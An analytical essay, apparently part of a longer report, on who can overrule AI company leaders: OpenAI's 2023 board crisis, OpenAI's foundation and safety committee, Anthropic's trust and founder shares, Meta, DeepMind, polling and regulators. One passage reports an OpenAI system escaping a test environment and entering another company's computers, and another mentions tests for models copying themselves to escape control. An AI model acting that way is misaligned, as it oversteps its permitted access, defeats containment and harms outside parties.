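Employees who cared mainly about their shares would have wanted Altman back even if they thought him dishonest. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $1 million if Altman returns and the sale goes ahead, and $200,000 if he stays away and it collapses. If the letter raises the chance of his return from 30% to 80%, the expected value of the shares rises from $440,000 to $840,000. The employee also gives up nothing by signing if the threat works, because nobody has to leave.

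Employees' financial stake explains the near-unanimity of the letter better than trust in Altman does, and the share sale went ahead after he returned. It explains the first resignations less well. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his own equity that weekend, though on his lawyer's instructions he refused to say what it was worth. Comparing the shareholdings of signers and non-signers would be a better test, but there were so few non-signers that the result might still be inconclusive.

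Later events also do not show whether staff and investors supported Altman because they trusted him or because they had money at stake. He kept his post after former colleagues accused him in court of dishonesty, but by then investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so even staff and investors who doubted his honesty had a strong financial reason to keep him. Only a fall in OpenAI's value would show how much of their support depended on money.

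### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft's leverage is the explanation that best fits the timing of the board's reversal. Through Sunday the directors resisted the executives, the investors and Nadella, and appointed a new chief executive. They gave way the day after Microsoft offered to hire everyone. Before the offer, employees who wanted to leave would have had to find jobs separately and could not be sure that their colleagues would follow. The offer let them threaten to move together to Microsoft, where they could keep working with the same people.

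Microsoft's investment gave it no vote on OpenAI's board. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff mattered because they were willing to move, and it could hardly have hired almost all of them if they had thought the board was right. Other employers could have taken some of them too. On Monday morning Murati urged Nadella to show public support for the team so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", the heads of the rivals Google DeepMind and xAI.

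Nadella's backing was also a judgement about Altman. Although OpenAI's directors had publicly questioned Altman's candour, Nadella tried to have him reinstated, then offered him a research team within three days of the dismissal. Hamdani and Kastiel's theory predicts that investors will act this way when they think a leader adds unique value. But Nadella would have had good commercial reasons to do the same for a leader he merely found useful.

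### The board's silence

A fuller public explanation of the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman would probably not have won over everyone. Murati heard the reasons on Sunday and still worked for his return. Sutskever, who had written many of them down, changed sides on Monday.

It might still have affected the rest of the staff, who did not know that Murati's complaints had contributed to the dismissal. In their letter, they protested the directors' decision to replace her as interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind". She said Murati had wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision but seemed uninterested in telling her own team about her part in it.

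The directors stayed silent partly because they had prepared poorly. They had a long memo whose claims they had not verified, and publishing it would probably have exposed Murati as its main source. If they had interviewed the people it named, they could have given the staff a few well-supported examples on the first day. They had also chosen an interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision. Sutskever did not expect the staff to feel strongly either way, so the directors had no plan for a revolt.

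### What the board could not control

The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. Loyalty to Altman probably explains the first resignations, which showed the directors that they could lose essential people. The pending share sale gave many other employees a reason to support his return, whatever they thought of him. Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to leave believable, and the directors gave them little reason to stay.

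Better preparation would have improved the directors' chances, but it might not have saved them. OpenAI's founders had taken away investors' votes but could not stop staff from leaving. If nearly all the researchers had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but the people who made its models would have been doing similar work for a company with ordinary duties to its shareholders.

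Even a director who cared only about the mission could therefore have had good reason to back down. Toner's remark about destroying the company was in line with Brockman's own earlier statement that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for humanity. But the staff were threatening to take the work elsewhere, so destroying OpenAI would not have stopped anyone from building AGI. The directors had to compare Altman's return under a weakened board with his move to Microsoft, where OpenAI's board would have no authority over him.

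This problem does not depend on the details of OpenAI's old structure. The nonprofit still controlled the company after its reorganisation in October 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*), but staff could still resign. Nolan reported that Nvidia's directors, who answer to ordinary shareholders, reinstated Jensen Huang in 2026 only days after their chair had said they did not intend to.

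Altman's fame among the general public seems to have mattered little. Ortutay and O'Brien report that even in 2026, fewer people in the San Francisco Bay Area jury pool knew who Altman was than knew who Musk was, and some had heard of ChatGPT but not of Altman. In November 2023, the trust that mattered came from a few hundred employees and a handful of investors, who could withdraw their work or money from OpenAI within days.

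## Who can overrule the leaders of AI companies

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. OpenAI has since reorganised, and Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 under rules that divide power between a trust, the founders and the staff. The table compares these two companies with Meta and Google DeepMind.

| Company | Who can dismiss its chief executive | Who chooses those people | Who can stop a model's release | What outsiders can see |
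|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The commercial company's board | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Altman or a designated alternative; the foundation's Safety and Security Committee | A published safety framework and an agreement with California |
| Anthropic | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (four directors) and the founders (three) | Management; the prospectus sets out no explicit rule that the board decides | A prospectus and a listed company's regular reports |
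| Meta | The board | Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes | Zuckerberg and managers who answer to him | A listed company's regular reports and a published safety framework |
| Google DeepMind | Google's management | The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Google's management | Alphabet's reports, which say little about DeepMind's governance |

The board can dismiss the chief executive at three of the four companies. The companies differ more in who chooses the directors and in whether anyone outside management can block a model.

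### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general preserves the foundation's right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation could therefore still force Altman out by replacing any directors who refused to dismiss him.

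The memorandum also gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee explicit power to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

This milder power may be more useful than the power to dismiss. In the earlier example, directors who could only keep or dismiss their leader would tolerate harm of up to 15. If they could instead delay a release at a loss of 2 and keep the leader, they should act against any harm greater than 2. Employees also have less reason to revolt over a late product than over the loss of their chief executive. The advantage disappears if the leader would resign over a delay.

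The committee has to intervene to stop a release, however, because the ordinary process leaves the decision with Altman. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published procedure for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or a designated alternative, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee's consent isn't required, so a release goes ahead if the committee is too busy or poorly informed to act. Its authority in practice therefore depends on how much it learns about a model beforehand, and much of that information must come from people who work for Altman.

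Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has its own financial interest, a 26% stake worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by the time of the Musk trial. A delay that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the foundation about $11 billion that it could otherwise spend on charity, which even directors who aren't greedy could find hard to accept. Aprill still prefers the settlement to earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants and had little control over the business.

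OpenAI has partly shielded two people from this conflict. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, became a foundation director in September 2026. He attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer, so he can hear the company's plans without owing its investors a director's duties.

Christiano is unlikely to defer to Altman out of admiration. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His reputation also predates his seat, so a public resignation would embarrass OpenAI more than it would hurt him. That gives him some influence even if the rest of the committee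 outvotes him.

Christiano's reputation could also reassure people who know nothing about the committee's work. He seems to have anticipated this, writing that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders would need to know when the committee had asked for a change and whether OpenAI had made it. Without that information, they couldn't tell whether a committee that never objects in public had settled every dispute privately or had never challenged the company.

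### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a trust with five trustees the power to choose most of its directors, and tried to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now has the right to elect and remove four of seven.

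The trust does this through a single Class T share, which pays nothing and never expires. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its listing, states that this share carries no vote on matters put to shareholders generally.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public can vote them out. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thought might help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees are a useful check on Anthropic's leaders only if they are willing to go against people who may have recruited them.

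By late October 2026, Anthropic's trust had four members and a vacancy. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Theranos's directors were also eminent in other fields, and they did not probe what its founder told them. Anthropic's trustees have a different job: they choose directors and need not evaluate each model themselves, but they have to be able to tell whether those directors are asking the right questions.

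The vacancy arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But rules that bar trustees from holding a financial interest in the company do little about what they may hope to earn from it later. Banning trustees from joining the company for several years after they leave the trust would address this with few drawbacks.

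### What the trust can block

Reports differ on how much authority the trust has beyond choosing directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

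Both accounts could be right if the trust blocks decisions through its directors. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, before the listing, the company's certificate of incorporation required it to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Presumably the trust could then ask its directors to vote against them. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that an older version of the certificate gave the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale of stock with at least half the votes. Part-time trustees would have to work quickly to stop such a sale.

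The trust also needs to fill its seats on the board. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. For at least five months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The trust had the right to choose a majority, but the vacancy left it without one, without anyone having to weaken its legal powers. loops found that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

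### The founders' share and the employees' vote

Until 2026 Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. Before its listing, the company asked existing shareholders to approve collective voting control for its seven founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the change was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders.

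Anthropic's founders jointly own a company that holds one special share, called Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to the prospectus, public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

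The Class F share gives the founders a more durable majority than a typical dual-class structure would. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and Lichtenberg's figures imply a total of roughly 17 billion, so together they own about 10% of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2%. In a typical dual-class structure, they would then need about 49 votes per share to keep a majority. The Class F share gives them 50.1% of the votes however little stock they own, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it.

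Such a wide gap between votes and ownership usually worries investors, but founders who give most of their shares away also have less to gain from a reckless release that raises the share price. They still keep some influence over the donated stock. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

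No founder controls the Class F share alone. If all seven take part, Amodei needs three others to agree with him, so even with the support of his sister Daniela, the company's president and chair, he would need two more. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are cast in proportion to those of the public shareholders. Elon Musk, by contrast, needs nobody else's consent at SpaceX. The arrangement limits Amodei only if the other founders are willing to disagree with him, and people who started a company together may see most questions the same way.

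Employees may also get to vote on one of the directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust appoints that person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic could put her there because Nasdaq exempts "controlled" companies from the rule that such committees be independent.

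Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Suppose the trustees decided to remove Dario Amodei, but the designated director supported him. The trust could replace its other three directors at once, but the founders would still have their own three. If the nominating committee refused to let the trust remove the designated director, and the staff voted to keep that director, Amodei would have four sympathetic directors out of seven.

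OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would not need to make such a threat, because they would have a vote on the seat that decides the majority. This arrangement is defensible, since employees know the company well and trustees who answer to nobody can make mistakes. If staff voted with the trust, a dismissal would also be much harder to resist afterwards. But employees who own shares and admire the founders would have the same reasons to keep a leader as those who signed the letter at OpenAI. This part of the structure is likely to be weakest when employees strongly trust the leader or stand to lose a lot of money if he leaves.

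### How Anthropic's rules can change

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The certificate of incorporation suggests that stockholders have less power over the trust than the critique feared. In it, loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock would require the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several share classes.

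Both readings can be true, because the trust also has its own agreement. According to loops, any procedure for shareholders to dissolve the trust must be in that agreement. Neither the agreement nor a voting agreement that might restrict the trust's choice of directors was public in early October 2026. Someone with only the certificate could therefore see that the trust's share was well protected, but not whether the trust itself was. Stokel-Walker, writing after the prospectus came out, says that changing the structure would require substantial agreement from several parties.

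The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. The trust has no such limit, so its relative power should grow as founders leave. This gives Anthropic a kind of sunset rule, but it depends on the founders' presence rather than a fixed number of years, so a founder who has lost everyone's confidence could keep power for decades if two colleagues stayed.

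### Meta and Google DeepMind

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, owned about 13% of the company in 2025 but had about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The directors can dismiss him, but he has enough votes to replace them. Outside shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, and Zuckerberg has used his majority to defeat those proposals. In 2025 Meta published a framework that describes when it would withhold a dangerous model or stop developing it, but the people who apply it answer to him.

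Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he would keep his job even if every other shareholder distrusted him. Meta therefore offers little evidence about whether public trust in a leader weakens oversight. It does show the control Anthropic's founders would have without the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, except that one founder holds that control at Meta and seven would share it at Anthropic.

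Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 and is among the most admired people in the field, but he works for Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the shareholder votes in its parent company, Alphabet, in 2025.

Hassabis and his co-founders had tried to change this. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it did not name. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for more autonomy, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They reasoned that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks. Two years later it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

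If DeepMind had gained the independence it wanted from Google, an outside body might have restrained both Google and DeepMind, but DeepMind's leaders would also have escaped the employer that could overrule them. Google's refusal kept an effective check on Hassabis in place, but the check was commercial, and nothing obliges Google to use it for safety. Google also seems to have trusted him a great deal, since it gave him a larger laboratory. Trust in a leader evidently need not weaken the body above him when that body owns the company, pays for the research and has a powerful business without him.

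### Founder control as protection for a mission

Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that investors might otherwise push the company away from its purpose. The law already lets a public benefit corporation's directors put safety ahead of profit in some decisions, and makes it hard for shareholders to sue them for it. But shareholders can still vote, and without the founders' share, they could elect three directors who wanted faster releases. The prospectus, as quoted by KSL, calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

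That argument rests on trust in particular people. It is close to Hamdani and Kastiel's account of how founders get extra votes, except that investors supposedly trust these founders' judgement about humanity's interests as well as their ability to make money.

The founders' votes add less protection for the mission than they seem to, because the trust can already choose most of the directors. The trust has no vote on general shareholder matters, so the founders' votes stop public investors from winning a vote on a merger or a change to the company's rules. But Delaware law normally requires the board to approve either of those first, and a trust with all its seats filled would control the board. Much of what the founders gained is protection for themselves, including some against the trust.

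Evidence on investors' returns cannot settle the matter. Lichtenberg cites data compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This undermines the claim that founder control is always bad for shareholders. But Cremers and colleagues found that dual-class companies still had a premium well beyond three years, and popular companies are the ones that can demand extra votes.

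Extra votes also don't protect leaders from other kinds of pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it will probably need more outside money. Rijo reports that Google, which holds mainly non-voting shares, can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Holmes, Neumann and Bankman-Fried kept control only as long as their companies could do without outside money, and Anthropic's spending commitments place it under the same constraint.

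Competition may matter even more. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work unilaterally and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. If so, removing shareholders' influence will not by itself make the company more cautious. The founders could accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but they might still decide that falling behind rivals was worse than pressing ahead.

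Altman makes a similar case for OpenAI, though he does not have voting control. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he defended the company's "incredibly complicated structure" in a Fortune interview, saying OpenAI must be able to act against its shareholders' interests. He said that if AI development had to slow down, he would tell investors so, and that this would be "not a hard decision". OpenAI's structure allows him to do this but does not require it. If he changed his mind, the Safety and Security Committee would have to act in his place.

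The objection to limiting investors' power is that someone else must gain the power they lose. Popular AI argues that Anthropic's structure leaves a small group to decide how its models behave and who may use them. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Altman himself worries about a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI. Investors are a poor check on dangers to the public, but they are numerous, they can change their minds, and at WeWork they stopped a founder whom the directors had indulged. Taking away their votes is easier to justify if the power goes to a body that has no stake in the company and no reason to fear its founders. Anthropic's trust meets the first condition, but the nominating committee and the staff vote make it doubtful that it fully meets the second.

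### Powers that someone has used

OpenAI's directors used their strongest power in November 2023, when they fired the chief executive, but they reversed the decision within days. Google used its authority as DeepMind's owner to refuse the lab's leaders the independence they wanted, and that decision lasted. These are the two clear cases at the four companies of someone overruling a leader on a question of control, and neither involved stopping a model.

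No public record shows OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halting a release that Altman wanted, or Anthropic's trust removing a director or choosing one whom the founders opposed. Unused powers can still restrain a chief executive, who may drop a plan because they expect it to be refused. But an outsider couldn't distinguish this from the committee and the trust agreeing with everything. OpenAI's committee could show the difference by publishing, after each major release, what changes it had requested and whether the company had made them. Anthropic's trust could show its independence more easily, by keeping all four of its board seats filled.

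## Lawmakers, regulators and famous AI executives, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers and regulators can act against an AI company when its own directors will not. Because they answer to voters, directly or indirectly, they might be lenient with an executive whom the public trusts. But recent polls give little evidence that the public trusts the leaders of AI companies.

### How much the public trusts AI leaders

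In April 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 American adults how favourably they viewed several technology executives. Verasight reported the results in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and companion pages on Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang.

| Executive | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither | Not familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
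| Altman | 18% | 28% | 24% | 31% |
| Huang | 18% | 12% | 25% | 45% |
| Amodei | 12% | 13% | 24% | 50% |

Only Huang had clearly more admirers than critics, and almost half the sample did not know who he was. In late November 2026, during the crisis at Nvidia, YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang* (2026) found that Americans were about twice as likely to call his return to the company a bad idea as a good one.

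Mark Zuckerberg's ratings differ widely between pollsters. In December 2025, Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 registered voters, of whom 33% viewed him favourably and 49% unfavourably, according to Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). In the same poll, 26% viewed Altman favourably, 30% viewed him unfavourably and 44% had no opinion. Six months earlier, Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025) had put unfavourable views of Zuckerberg at 74%. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, published both polls. In both, more voters viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably than favourably. The earlier poll covered only 541 voters, but its sampling error of about four points can't explain the 25-point gap. Differences in method are a more likely cause than a sudden improvement in his reputation.

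CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 71% did not trust Zuckerberg, 70% did not trust Musk and 69% did not trust Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%. Only 24% trusted Amodei, according to TechSpot. The shares who trusted and distrusted Altman total 100%, which suggests that respondents could not say they had no opinion, so some of the distrust of Amodei may come from people who had never heard of him.

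Musk's many admirers are mostly Republicans. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,086 adults in early 2025, 73% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats viewed him favourably, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg deeply unpopular among U.S. adults in new survey* (2025). A politician whose voters are mostly Republican might have hesitated to confront him, while a Democrat had good reason to do so.

Trust in technology leaders as a group is low too. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that 33% of Americans told Pew in November 2026 that they had confidence in technology leaders, a lower share than for any other group in the survey. Pew's standard question is how much confidence people have in each group to act in the public's best interests. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,111 adults this question in October 2025, 28% had at least a fair amount of confidence in elected officials.

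People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily trust the government to control them. In February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The share of Democrats who doubted the government rose from 54% to 74% in two years, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. The White House changed hands in between, so many people were probably judging the president rather than the regulators.

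Even so, most people want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Among Republicans, the figures were 58% and 9%. An official who goes easy on a famous AI executive is therefore probably not following public opinion. If officials do defer to these executives, it is probably because of their own admiration, money, or dependence on what the company makes.

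### Altman at the Senate in May 2023

Altman's first appearance before Congress is the usual example of lawmakers' admiration. On 16 May 2023 he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry. He had dinner with about 60 House members the evening before.

Altman told the senators that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape human control, and audits by independent experts. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman answered that he loved his current job.

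One senator took the unusual step of asking the head of a company whether he would like to regulate his own industry. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress and pleading for regulation. Neither senator had much reason to treat that plea as proof of good faith, since Sam Bankman-Fried had also asked Congress for rules before FTX collapsed.

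The hearing was not wholly deferential, however, and senators heard objections to Altman's plan. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus warned about a few companies gaining too much influence, and Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of creating a new agency.

Congress did not adopt the plan either, and by the end of 2025 it had created no licensing agency for AI. If senators had simply deferred to Altman, they would have created the regulator he asked for. Their inaction has more ordinary explanations, since Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law. Altman may have gained a reputation as the executive who wanted to be regulated, without any burden on OpenAI while no bill was close to passing.

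That reputation did not protect OpenAI from the existing regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In July 2023, two months after the hearing, news outlets reported that the FTC was investigating the company. The FTC had sent OpenAI a long demand for records on subjects that included ChatGPT's false statements about real people.

### OpenAI and binding rules

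OpenAI's positions on European regulation are a better guide to how much the senators should have relied on Altman's testimony. A week after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. He withdrew the threat within days. That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk.

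In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and let the state's attorney general sue. The company argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk, the best-known man in the industry, supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

By 2025 OpenAI was also asking the federal government for relief from state AI laws, in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that May, Altman said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing their models would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. The kind of licence he had proposed two years earlier could well have required such approval.

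He might reasonably have changed his mind. The models of 2025 had not caused the disasters some people feared in 2023, and Chinese developers had become stronger competitors. OpenAI could also prefer one federal law to fifty state laws without contradicting itself. But it opposed California's rules when no federal law existed to replace them, so in practice its position meant fewer binding rules.

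Altman has since moved back towards emphasizing caution. In September 2026 he said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The month before, the company had paused training for two weeks after one of its systems escaped a test environment and got into another company's computers. Altman also called for common standards across AI companies and cooperation between the United States and China.

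The pause is better evidence of caution than anything he told the Senate, because OpenAI gave something up to do it. But OpenAI chose when to start it and when it had done enough. A statute would have stayed in force throughout, whereas a legislator who took his 2023 testimony as a lasting commitment would have been wrong by 2025, and one who relied on his 2025 testimony would have been wrong by 2026.

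### Musk inside the government

Musk came much closer to the agencies that oversaw him. He had spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, and in January 2025 Trump gave him a temporary government post. Musk became the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that cut staff and spending across federal agencies. In a court filing that February, a White House official said Musk had no formal authority to make government decisions. He could still have had a great deal of real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because officials knew the president backed him.

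Several cuts affected agencies with power over Musk's companies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which investigates Tesla's driver-assistance software, lost staff that February, including specialists in automated driving. Reuters reported that the Food and Drug Administration had dismissed about 20 people from the office that reviews brain implants, including some who worked on applications from Musk's company Neuralink. Within days, the agency asked some of them to return. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises payment services, stopped most of its work on the orders of its acting director. Musk had posted "CFPB RIP" online, and his company X had announced its own payment service the month before.

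The claim that Musk sought these cuts to help his companies is an allegation. The February dismissals mostly hit recent hires across the government, so they would have affected some of his companies' regulators even if nobody had targeted them. Republicans had wanted to weaken the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau long before Musk entered politics. In April 2025, Democratic staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee estimated that his companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability to federal agencies when Trump took office. That figure does not measure penalties that agencies dropped because of Musk.

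The conflict of interest is easier to establish. The White House said that Musk would step aside if his government work conflicted with his business interests. This left him to spot the conflicts, just as Tesla had left him to decide which tweets needed a lawyer's review. An agency's staff could not tell whether he had stepped aside from a decision about their budget, and they had good reason to fear losing their jobs if they pressed an investigation.

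Some regulators still pursued Musk and his companies. The SEC sued Musk six days before Trump's inauguration, accusing him of disclosing his purchases of Twitter shares too late and so underpaying other investors by at least $150 million. The agency continued the case while he worked in the government. In October 2025, after he had left, the highway safety agency opened an investigation into the driving software in about 2.9 million Teslas.

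Public trust explains little of Musk's power in this period. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* found that more Americans already viewed him negatively than positively in the first weeks of his government role. His power depended mainly on Trump, and he lost it quickly. When the two men quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Like Trump's earlier favour, this threat was not a form of oversight, because it had nothing to do with how the companies had behaved.

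### Does access soften enforcement?

Musk's case cannot show what access usually does, because nobody else has had a comparable role. Researchers have studied weaker forms of access across many companies. In *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (2014), Maria Correia measured companies' connections by their political donations and lobbying spending. She compared how often the SEC took enforcement action against connected and unconnected companies, and how heavily it penalised them.

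Politically connected companies were less likely to face enforcement, and those that did received lower penalties on average. Leniency was more strongly associated with donations when they went to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC, and with lobbying when companies lobbied the SEC directly or hired lobbyists who had worked there. This pattern fits an explanation based on influence, since better behavior by connected companies would not easily explain why the choice of politician or lobbyist made a difference.

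But companies choose whether to donate and lobby, so Correia could not rule out every other explanation. A company with skilled lawyers might both hire the right lobbyists and keep its accounts within the law. Researchers also see only the misconduct that someone has detected. In *Is the SEC Captured?* (2017), Heese, Khan and Ramanna studied an earlier stage of oversight, the letters in which SEC staff question companies' financial reports. They found that connected companies were more likely to receive these letters and that their reviews were more substantial. This is compatible with Correia's findings if staff examine connected companies closely but the agency is slower to punish them.

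Executives' personal access to officials also seems to be valuable. Brown and Huang, in *All the President's Friends* (2020), used White House visitor records from the Obama years and found that companies' shares tended to rise after their executives met senior officials. When Trump unexpectedly won the 2016 election, shares of companies whose executives had that access did worse than others. Investors evidently valued the access, but they may have been expecting contracts or useful information rather than gentler enforcement.

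None of these studies measures fame or trust. Obscure companies can buy access, and fame doesn't guarantee it. The studies are still relevant to AI leaders because fame can bring the same access without a donation, as it did for Altman in 2023. In the Morning Consult poll for Tech Oversight, 61% of voters thought technology companies had too much influence in Washington. When asked about a White House dinner whose guests had included Zuckerberg and Altman, 42% thought such events gave companies undue influence, while 35% saw them as a chance for policymakers to hear industry's concerns.

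### The FTC and the states in 2026

Access does not reliably protect AI companies, including OpenAI, from investigation. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported the same month that the FTC had later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

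Testimony matters because a company can answer a document request through its lawyers, but an executive under questioning has to say what they personally knew. That makes it harder for a leader to take public credit for a company's safety record and then blame subordinates for its failures, as Richard Scrushy did at HealthSouth.

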